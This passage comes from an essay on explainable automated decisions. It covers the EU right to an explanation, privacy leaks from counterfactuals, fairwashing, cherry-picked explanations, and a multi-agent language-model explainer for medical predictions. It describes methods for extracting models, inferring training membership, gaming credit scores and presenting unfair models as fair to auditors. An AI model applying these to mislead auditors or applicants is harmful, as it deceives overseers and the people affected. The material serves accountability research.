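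Perhaps only the authority or court will gain technical understanding, since applicants still have no direct right to learn how much each item counts. The expert's list of other people's scores would help show whether the company applied its rule consistently, but not how often the rule is wrong. The ruling does least for ethical and democratic understanding. A company could accurately explain that it lowers people's scores because of their address, which would describe its principles without justifying them, and a voter who has never been scored has no claim under Article 15. Górski warns that technical limits and trade secrecy can together reduce explanations to the minimum that the law requires and technology allows.

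American law has moved back and forth on whether a model's complexity excuses a failure to explain its decisions. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and in 2022 and 2023 the federal consumer finance regulator said they could not avoid this duty by claiming that a model was too complex to explain. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. A Colorado law requiring explanations of consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

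### What legal experts made of a bank's explanations

If companies can answer with counterfactuals and similar tools, it matters whether these help anyone contest a decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR specialists about this. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and then held six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank used a model trained on German credit data to refuse loans to high-risk customers, and the experts judged explanations meant for those customers.

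Everyone saw a chart of which inputs matter to the model overall. Each expert also saw two of three types of explanation for individual refusals: a chart of what each input contributed, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules giving the reason for the refusal and a way to avoid it. They judged each type twice, once for a customer the model rightly rated as high-risk and once for a customer it misjudged.

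The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The overall chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer's case. A small majority thought counterfactuals would help someone contest a refusal, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. Their answers did not differ noticeably depending on whether the model had been right about the customer.

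State and colleagues identified two trade-offs from the interviews. The first is between how much an explanation contains and how easy it is to understand. They suggest easing this by giving explanations in layers of increasing detail. The second is between the interests and rights of the bank and those of the customer. No questionnaire respondent had seen a conflict of interest, but in the interviews one expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions", while others thought that a simple, well-framed explanation could prevent disputes. One expert suggested independent oversight.

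The study covered only nine experts, too few to represent lawyers in general, and its findings are not presented as representative. Its design may also have made the conflict look milder than it is. The experts answered the questionnaire from the bank's side, and the researchers assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully, neither of which matches CK's experience.

### What an explanation can give away

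A company that cites secrecy is sometimes justified, because explanations can reveal more than their authors intend. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes three risks. Someone may use explanations to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, to infer missing and often sensitive details about a person, or to copy the model. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers inferred people's race and gender from explanations and reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values.

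The loan model is easy to copy because it has three inputs and the boundary between approval and refusal is a flat plane in the space they form. Three well-chosen counterfactuals that lie exactly on the boundary are enough to locate it, so a competitor who collected them could reproduce every decision without seeing the formula. Copying a large neural network takes many more explanations because its boundary is far more complicated.

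Revealing who was in the training data harms people who never asked for an explanation. Past borrowers might not want an employer to know they once took out a loan. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker could learn from released counterfactuals without access to the model. They used four datasets and four ways of generating counterfactuals, and gave the attacker a small sample of other records from the same population.

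They measured how often the attack ranked a person from the training data above an outsider, where guessing would succeed half the time. The attack succeeded 60 to 69 per cent of the time on a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, but only 49 to 53 per cent of the time, close to guessing, on the other three datasets, which had between 10,000 and about 200,000 people. So there is clear evidence of the risk, but only from one small dataset. Babaei and colleagues think that realistic counterfactuals leak the most, since some methods borrow values from real people's records. Yet their highest figure came from Wachter and colleagues' method, which doesn't do this.

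Companies can reduce the danger without abandoning explanations. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to a calculation so that it is hard to tell whether any one person's record was included. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that counterfactuals made attacks on training data highly effective. It also found that training a model with privacy protection need not make its explanations worse. Where this works, past borrowers' privacy doesn't justify a lender telling the applicant nothing.

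### Gaming and real improvement

People can also use an explanation to game a system, changing an input without changing what it was meant to measure. The loan applicant pays 1,500 euros a month on debts. According to the refusal notice, 1,390 euros would be low enough from March, when only one late payment would still count. Suppose the applicant's brother lends the money to clear a credit card that costs 110 euros a month, and the applicant repays him 110 euros a month instead. The recorded payments fall to 1,390 euros and the loan is approved, but the applicant still pays 1,500 euros a month.

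This case would do the lender little harm. If the model is right about the effect of debt, the applicant's true chance of repaying is 78.6 per cent, slightly below the required 80. But if the applicant had moved 1,375 euros of monthly payments to relatives straight after the refusal, the lender would have approved someone with a 57 per cent chance of repaying. If many people did this, the lender's losses would rise, and it might raise its threshold for everyone, including applicants who had reported their debts honestly.

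But some changes of this kind are real improvements. An applicant who pays off the card from savings gets the same score as the one who borrowed from a brother, but really does have 110 euros more to spare each month. One expert who answered State and colleagues' questionnaire praised counterfactuals for telling customers how to improve their creditworthiness. Another suspected that a chart wrongly implied customers could help their chances by moving money from savings to a current account. The same kind of explanation can encourage real improvement or gaming, depending on whether the input it names affects a person's ability to repay.

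Some cases lie in between, such as stretching a car loan over more years, which lowers the monthly payments and makes default less likely for now but raises the total cost. The possibility of gaming is often a better reason to change the inputs than to hide them. For example, the lender could ask about private debts and check bank statements. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, because the people the system is meant to catch are among those most eager to learn the rules.

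### Choosing among true accounts

A company can explain a decision accurately and still choose the explanation that suits it. Suppose the lender also issued the applicant's credit card and earns interest on the balance. It would rather not suggest paying the card off, so it writes that an income of 3,860 euros would have been enough for approval. This is true, and by one reasonable measure it is the smallest change that would have worked. If the applicant asks for the main reason, the lender can compare them with people who only just passed despite three late payments, which again makes low income the main reason. The applicant never hears about the debt, which they could have started to reduce.

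In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that methods like SHAP and counterfactuals, which explain a complex model's decision after it has been made, cannot achieve the law's aims in adversarial contexts. They call a context cooperative when everyone wants the most helpful explanation, as when a company debugs its own model. A disputed loan refusal is adversarial because the company expects the customer to use the explanation against it. The methods can give many different explanations of the same decision, so the company can pick one that is hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues would rather test the decisions directly, and they would forbid models that people cannot interpret where society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion.

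The Dun & Bradstreet ruling only partly answers this argument. A company that must explain the principles "actually applied" may not invent them, but if it may answer with a counterfactual, it can still choose which one. Still, CK's case suggests that Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling such explanations pointless or even harmful. The good score she received contradicted the refusal, and the contradiction became part of her case. Even a self-serving explanation can help someone if it commits the company to a statement that a court can check, though CK needed years of litigation to benefit from it.

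### Making an unfair model look fair

A company can go further and present a fair-looking imitation of an unfair model as an explanation of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and showed how to do it systematically. One of their models used American census data to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In the group whose complaints the explanation had to answer, the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much differed by 13 percentage points.

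The researchers then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model, penalising errors, length and unfairness. The best list agreed with the model in 90.8 per cent of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points, less than half the model's. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input to the model and the least important to the list. For women who complained individually, the method could always find a rule list that gave the same result as the model and showed no unfairness among similar people.

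Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested such imitations on four datasets and several kinds of model. The imitations stayed about as accurate when applied to new people and to other models, so an auditor can't rely on a sudden fall in accuracy to expose one, even after the company updates its model. The researchers suggest calculating how fair or unfair an accurate imitation could be made to look. If the range is wide, an auditor should give little weight to the imitation the company presents. An auditor who had the decisions themselves could measure the 13-point gap without any explanation, which supports Bordt and colleagues' preference for testing decisions.

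### Whether an auditor can tell

Misleadingly selecting a true explanation is harder to detect than inventing a false one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she needed to earn up to 10,000 euros more and work for two more years. She does both and gets the loan. Bob did not tell her that she would also have been approved if she had been a man. He claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest inputs, so he should have given her that one.

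In a test on census data, Hinns and colleagues had the provider secretly avoid any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming only to minimise the number of changes. An auditor who checked the first ten explanations would have found nothing wrong, but eight of the first hundred broke the stated rule. When the provider claimed to minimise the overall distance instead, ten explanations were enough to show a discrepancy.

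Manipulation is even harder to detect because many explanation methods start from random choices. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive inputs needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, so an auditor could easily mistake manipulation for luck. Even with all the code, the auditor can't know which alternatives the provider tried and dropped, or whether the provider chose its rule after seeing the results.

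*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It repeated a known attack that hides a model's reliance on a protected characteristic, and a new measure of explanation quality, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. But AXE catches explanations that name the wrong inputs, so it would not have flagged what Bob told Alice, which was true.

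Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance rather than trying to catch manipulation afterwards. In the loan case, a regulator could require every refusal letter to state, for each input, the change that would have been enough by itself to get the loan approved, so the lender could no longer leave out the debt.

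## How to decide whom an explanation must serve

A regulator that specifies in advance what a loan refusal letter must say has decided that the letter must serve the applicant, even if the lender would rather say less. Such a decision could plausibly rest on five grounds: how much a person has at stake, whether they could have avoided the system, whether they can act on an explanation, whether they are accountable for the outcome, and whether the law entitles them to an explanation. All five matter, but any one of them alone gives the wrong answer in some cases.

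### Five grounds for priority

Explanations take time, so nobody can demand one for every decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of new doctors, who have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues. Experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is more valuable. In general, people expect a decision-maker to explain when the decision affects somebody else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. These conditions are matters of degree. Weaker grounds for suspicion may be enough after a serious injury that a court could easily put right, and strong suspicion can justify asking for an explanation of a minor harm.

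The severity of the stakes is a better guide to how much an organisation should explain than to whom. When a system in an intensive care unit warns that a sedated patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, the patient has the most at stake, but the nurse needs to know what set off the warning. In the ICO's *Task 1*, part of the UK guidance on explaining AI decisions, a system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs much less explanation than one that sorts critically ill patients.

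**Inability to opt out.** People who cannot avoid a system depend more on understanding it, but this alone does not decide who should get an explanation. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) describes a similar idea in EU competition law, under which a dominant company may have to make its terms understandable and predictable to its business partners. Residents cannot avoid their town's traffic lights, yet few of them need to know why one turned red. A client who could have chosen another investment adviser may still be entitled to an explanation if the adviser loses their money.

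**Power to act.** One test is whether a person could act on the explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a casino has no reason to ask a winning roulette player to explain the bet, because it cannot recover the money or use the answer next time. The test works for roulette, but applied more widely it would reward institutions for making people powerless. A benefits office that abolished appeals could then argue that claimants no longer needed explanations. People may also need an explanation before they have any power to act. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public views of automated decisions, an American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

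**Responsibility for the outcome.** Someone who has to answer for a decision needs to understand it. But organisations sometimes hold people responsible for things they barely control, a position M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", as Zhu and colleagues note. Suppose a warehouse makes its night supervisor responsible for robots that only the supplier can reprogram. If the robots start blocking a fire exit, the supplier's engineers need to know why more urgently than the supervisor does.

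**Legal entitlement.** If the same model refused two identical applicants, one in the EU and one in India, they would need to know the same things, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that only the EU has a right to an explanation. The rules can also depend on the date of the decision. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the UK moved on 5 February 2026 from a general ban on significant, wholly automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to a more permissive system of safeguards. The change was not retroactive, so the old rules still cover a refusal made on 4 February. An organisation has to meet its legal duties, but people to whom it has no such duty may still need an explanation.

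The law sometimes rightly helps people without giving them an explanation. Under American product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without finding out how the manufacturer chose the design.

### The most affected or the best placed to act

These grounds often point to different people. The hardest choice is usually between the person a decision affects most and the person best placed to do something about it.

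An explanation prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can use it. If a faulty update makes the lender refuse nearly everyone with debts, one engineer who understands the fault can correct thousands of decisions, while clear letters to the applicants might only produce complaints. Speed can matter too. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that too much detail could delay operators at a critical moment. Explaining a decision to the affected person can also become a substitute for making better decisions. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) warns that the EU's AI Act may permit poor automated decisions as long as the person gets some explanation, even one that doesn't help them challenge the result.

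But the person best placed to act may not want to. A lender may know that its threshold excludes many good customers and keep it because it is profitable. The affected person may also be the only one who knows about a mistake, such as the bank error behind the applicant's late payments. In a workbook that accompanies their guidance, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute describe the main aim of explaining a decision as justifying it to the person whose interests it affects. If that is right, the applicant has a claim to an explanation even when an engineer could make better use of one.

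The answer depends largely on whether the two people want the same thing and how much time there is. The nurse and the sedated patient both want the patient to recover, and time is short, so the nurse comes first. The lender and the applicant have different interests, so the applicant's explanation should not depend on the lender's goodwill. Before a decision takes effect, priority should go to whoever can still stop a mistake, and afterwards to the person who has to live with the result.

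An explanation may be able to serve the affected person through someone with more power. Bordt and colleagues note that an explanation can go to an outside examiner who investigates on the applicant's behalf. The applicant still needs to know enough to ask for an investigation.

### Choosing what to explain first

The UK guidance turns some of these considerations into a procedure. The ICO recommends starting before an organisation designs or buys a system:

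1. Learn the six types of explanation (rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact).
2. Give priority to rationale and responsibility, since most people will need to know why a decision came out as it did and who is responsible.
3. Consider the sector and the use. Medicine calls for evidence of safety and performance, and criminal justice for evidence of fairness.
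4. Consider the possible impact on the individual and on society, which affects both the choice of further types and their depth.
5. Make the remaining relevant types available as well, and record the choices and the reasons for them.

For a system that filters job applications, the ICO adds a fairness explanation because past discrimination may have shaped the training data. It suggests impact and data explanations might also help. For a system that looks for cancer in scans, it adds a safety and performance explanation because the system could fail without warning on an unfamiliar image. A lender following the same steps would probably add a fairness explanation, because lending has a history of discrimination, and a data explanation, because one wrong figure can cause a refusal.

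In ICO's *Task 6*, an organisation decides how to present its explanations by considering its sector, the decision's impact, the data, the urgency and what the audience already understands. It puts the most important explanations in a first layer and the others in further layers. Rationale and responsibility come first when the organisation prepares its records, but they needn't be in the first layer that the person reads. People should also be able to discuss the decision with a competent human being. Some explanations can come before the decision, as when a lender tells applicants which factors will matter.

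The ICO admits that choosing priorities is "not an exact science" and that the result may reflect what most people want. This is a weakness in the loan case, where most refused applicants may want to know what lowered their score, but the few whose files contain an error need to see the data first. The procedure also works better for deciding what to tell an affected person than for deciding between that person's needs and somebody else's. The organisation sets the priorities for explaining its own decisions, so it matters that a regulator can question its written reasons.

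### Writing down who must understand what

In Zhu and colleagues' template, designers first identify the person or group receiving the explanation, then specify what they should understand and why. The entries below show how the lender might complete the template for its loan officers.

| Part of the requirement | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Effective action: catching refusals that rest on misleading inputs |
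| Recipient | Loan officers who review refusals |
| Object | What the three inputs leave out |
| Scope and depth | Enough to question an input, but not to recalculate the weights |
| Permitted support | The application file and the bank's records |
| Evidence of attainment | Finding the misleading inputs in ten practice files and justifying each override |
| Budget | Half a day of training, then ten minutes for each refusal |
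| Revision | Whenever an input, a weight or the threshold changes |
| Who may revise it | The head of lending, after consulting the auditor |

The template's most useful addition to the UK procedure is the evidence of attainment. A lender could otherwise publish every recommended type of explanation without learning whether anyone understood it. If its officers missed seven of the ten misleading inputs, the lender would now find out and have to change the explanation or the training. Such a test suits employees better than applicants, who shouldn't have to pass one to get an explanation. The lender could test the applicants' letter on volunteers instead.

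Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requirements can conflict. An explanation that is enough to fix a fault immediately may leave out relationships that would interest a curious reader. A single account for a whole organisation may help people work together but hide disagreements that the public ought to hear about. The researchers ask designers to state which purposes and recipients they chose and which trade-offs they accept. They also say that a system need not serve everyone, and that understanding does not override safety, privacy or cost.

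The template records a choice but gives no method for making it. A lender could fill in the template perfectly and still always put its own managers first. The lender also needs the five grounds to defend its entry under "recipient".

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) suggests three simpler questions: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. It sorts recipients into developers, operators, validators (such as auditors) and subjects, who differ in their goals and in their knowledge of the technology and the field. The second question includes whether to explain one decision or the model's general behaviour, and how much computing the explanation needs. The third covers numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

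In their imagined hospital, a model predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days. The designers choose the clinician as the recipient of the explanation, because clinicians decide on treatment. They choose an attribution for each patient's prediction, since the hospital has little money for anything more elaborate, and present it as a bar chart with a one-sentence summary. Each choice is sensible, but together they leave the patient without an explanation. "The clinician" is also too broad a category, because a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor don't have the same amount of time to read a chart.

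Dhar and colleagues use the example to argue that designers should ask who loses out at each step, as well as who benefits. Here, the remedy might take little extra work. The hospital could keep the chart for the clinician and have someone explain it to the patient before discharge.

### What can reduce a conflict

Layering works best when readers differ mainly in how much they want to know. The first layer has to contain anything that would give a reader a reason to open the next one. In the loan case, this includes the figures the lender used, because an applicant can't spot a wrong income figure in a layer they had no reason to open.

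When readers need different content, an organisation can derive separate accounts from the same evidence. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a lasting record of a system's behaviour that can be the basis for many explanations but is not one itself. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which each account identifies its simplifications and links to the evidence, and a change in the evidence triggers a review of every account that depends on it. In one of their invented cases, a community is choosing between energy projects, and the public account leaves out an uncertainty that appears in the technical one. A named "explanation owner" must correct or withdraw the public account, and the decision-making body must consider whether to revisit the choice.

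Without such checks, accounts can easily become inconsistent. In the hospital example, the chart ranks a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure as the three main causes of the prediction. The suggested summary keeps the first two but replaces high blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions".

Separate accounts also cost money to maintain, but Zhu and colleagues warn that people can come to treat the shared record as the official interpretation. They recommend independent accounts where people need to challenge each other's claims. A consumer group that suspects the lender of discrimination, for example, should be able to analyse the decisions itself rather than rely on a version of the lender's analysis.

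Neither remedy helps when some people could use the information to do harm. An independent examiner can then inspect it for those who may not see it, as a court or data protection authority does with a disputed trade secret. The applicant has to trust the examiner, so the examiner should disclose which material it inspected and who pays it. The examiner also cannot learn everything from the lender's files. If nobody recorded why the payments were late, only the applicant can supply the reason.

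A simpler model can remove a conflict. If one formula predicts well enough and people can follow it, the engineer and the applicant no longer need different approximations of a neural network. Zhu and colleagues prefer this solution where it meets both needs. Where it doesn't, they suggest keeping a separate, simpler model for explanations, checking how often it agrees with the real one and disclosing where it is unreliable. The lender would most need to check cases near the threshold, where a small disagreement can turn an approval into a refusal.

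But *GFGE* cautions that a transparent model doesn't automatically meet a recipient's need. Even the simple loan formula doesn't answer the applicant's question about fairness, and its simplicity makes it easier to copy.

### A system that writes for different audiences

Language models could make it easy to produce a separate explanation for each audience. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) present XstrAI, a system that explains medical predictions to clinicians, patients and data scientists. They trained one model to predict diabetes and another to predict strokes, and used SHAP to work out how much each factor contributed to each prediction.

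For each case, the system stores the prediction and each factor's contribution to it on a fixed "card", which is the same for every audience. One language-model agent plans the explanation, another writes it, and a third checks it against the card and can send it back for up to two revisions. In one stroke case, the draft for the patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction. Both had counted against that prediction, so the reviewing agent sent the draft back.

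Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 alternatives on 208 cases. Three other language models ranked the texts for each audience. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, behind two models that had received a description of the reader in a single prompt. The judges' rankings agreed well for patients and data scientists but poorly for clinicians.

The researchers also measured how well the texts preserved the evidence and asked five people from each audience to rate six texts. The "patients" were people without medical or technical training.

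| | Clinicians | Data scientists | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the card on whether factors raised or lowered the prediction | 100% | 100% | 69.8% |
| Agreement with the card on the order of factors | 98.9% | 98.8% | 78.9% |
| Average places that changeable factors moved up | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| How understandable people found the texts (out of 5) | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

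The figures in the top three rows come from comparing the texts with the cards. For the first two, a language model extracted the directions and order. The order changes for patients by design, since the system puts factors they can change, such as weight, ahead of those they cannot, such as age.

The loss of direction is more worrying. Writing for patients doesn't seem to require it, because the single-prompt texts for patients scored about 99 per cent on the same measure. Some of XstrAI's shortfall in agreement may come from vague wording rather than false statements, but either way, a patient who can't tell whether a factor raised or lowered the estimate lacks important information. The judges still ranked XstrAI's texts first for patients, so a text can suit its audience well and still describe the model poorly.

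The human ratings provide little evidence about this problem. People rated only XstrAI's texts, so there was nothing to compare them with. The researchers asked people whether they understood the factors but didn't test their understanding. Fifteen people are also too few to show reliable differences between audiences.

### Whether each audience gets a different story

These results partly support the objection that layered explanations and separate accounts hide conflicts by telling each audience something different. If the patient's draft had gone out uncorrected, the patient would have believed that high blood pressure raised the estimate, while the clinician's text could have shown that it lowered it. Each might have been satisfied until they compared the two explanations. Dhar and colleagues raise a related concern, that developers may get detailed, layered explanations while the people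 affected get vague ones.

But accounts can differ without contradicting each other. Listing weight before age changes only the emphasis, and a short note that the text lists changeable factors first would prevent most misunderstandings. Reversing the stated effect of high blood pressure, however, makes the text false. A useful test is to imagine two readers comparing their accounts. It is fine if one account has more detail or answers a different question, but if the two contradict each other, at least one needs correcting.

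This test won't detect an account that is true but leaves out what matters most to its reader. To guard against this, every layer should be open to everyone unless there is a stated reason to restrict it, and the writer should note in each account what it omits. Someone other than the writer should compare the accounts.

Even then, the objection is right that layering can postpone a conflict over secrecy or privacy but can't settle it. If the lender puts other people's records in a deeper layer that applicants can't open, it is still withholding those records. It should say so openly, explain why, and say who can look at them instead.

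### The loan case

The grounds for priority can determine most of what the six people should receive. Before the lender sends a refusal, the loan officer comes first, because the officer can still stop a mistake. After that, the applicant comes first, because the applicant bears the loss, may know why the payments were late, and can change lenders but probably can't avoid credit scoring altogether. In the EU, the applicant may also have a legal right to an explanation. The engineer comes first only if there are signs of a fault affecting many people.

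| Person | Receives | Does not receive | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The score, the records behind each input and the limits on overriding it | Ethnicity and other details that only a fairness audit needs | The auditor, who reviews overrides |
| Applicant | The figures used, the change in each that would have been enough by itself, a realistic plan and a contact who can reconsider | Other people's records and the lender's methods for finding hidden debts | The ombudsman |
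| Engineer | The formula, its past versions, the input specifications and the logs | Names and addresses | Another engineer, who reruns old decisions |
| Auditor | All decisions and repayments, with the groups borrowers belong to | Names and addresses | The regulator |
| Ombudsman's investigator | The whole file on the disputed decision, including minutes, versions and any check for hidden debts | Unrelated borrowers' files, unless the complaint requires a comparison | The courts |
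| Voter | The formula, the reasons for the threshold, and approval and error rates by group | Individual cases, figures for very small groups and the methods for finding hidden debts | The auditor, who confirms the figures |

The applicant's need to plan and object outweighs the lender's wish to choose the most convenient reason. The lender's letter therefore has to cover all three inputs, even if the lender would rather not suggest paying off its own credit card. The lender should disclose the weights despite the risk of gaming, because honest applicants need to know what counts. It can keep secret how it looks for undeclared debts, because publishing those methods would mainly help people evade them. The voter should get detailed error rates, except for groups so small that the rate would reveal who had defaulted.

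Doshi-Velez and colleagues say a good explanation may answer why two similar cases had different results. The applicant also has to give something up here, because checking this personally would mean seeing other borrowers' files, and those borrowers' privacy comes first. The auditor makes the comparison instead. The formula always gives the same score to people with the same three inputs, so the auditor should concentrate on the officers, who may forgive a bank error for one customer and not for another. An applicant who doubts the auditor can ask the ombudsman's investigator to repeat the comparison, but will still have to trust someone else's findings.
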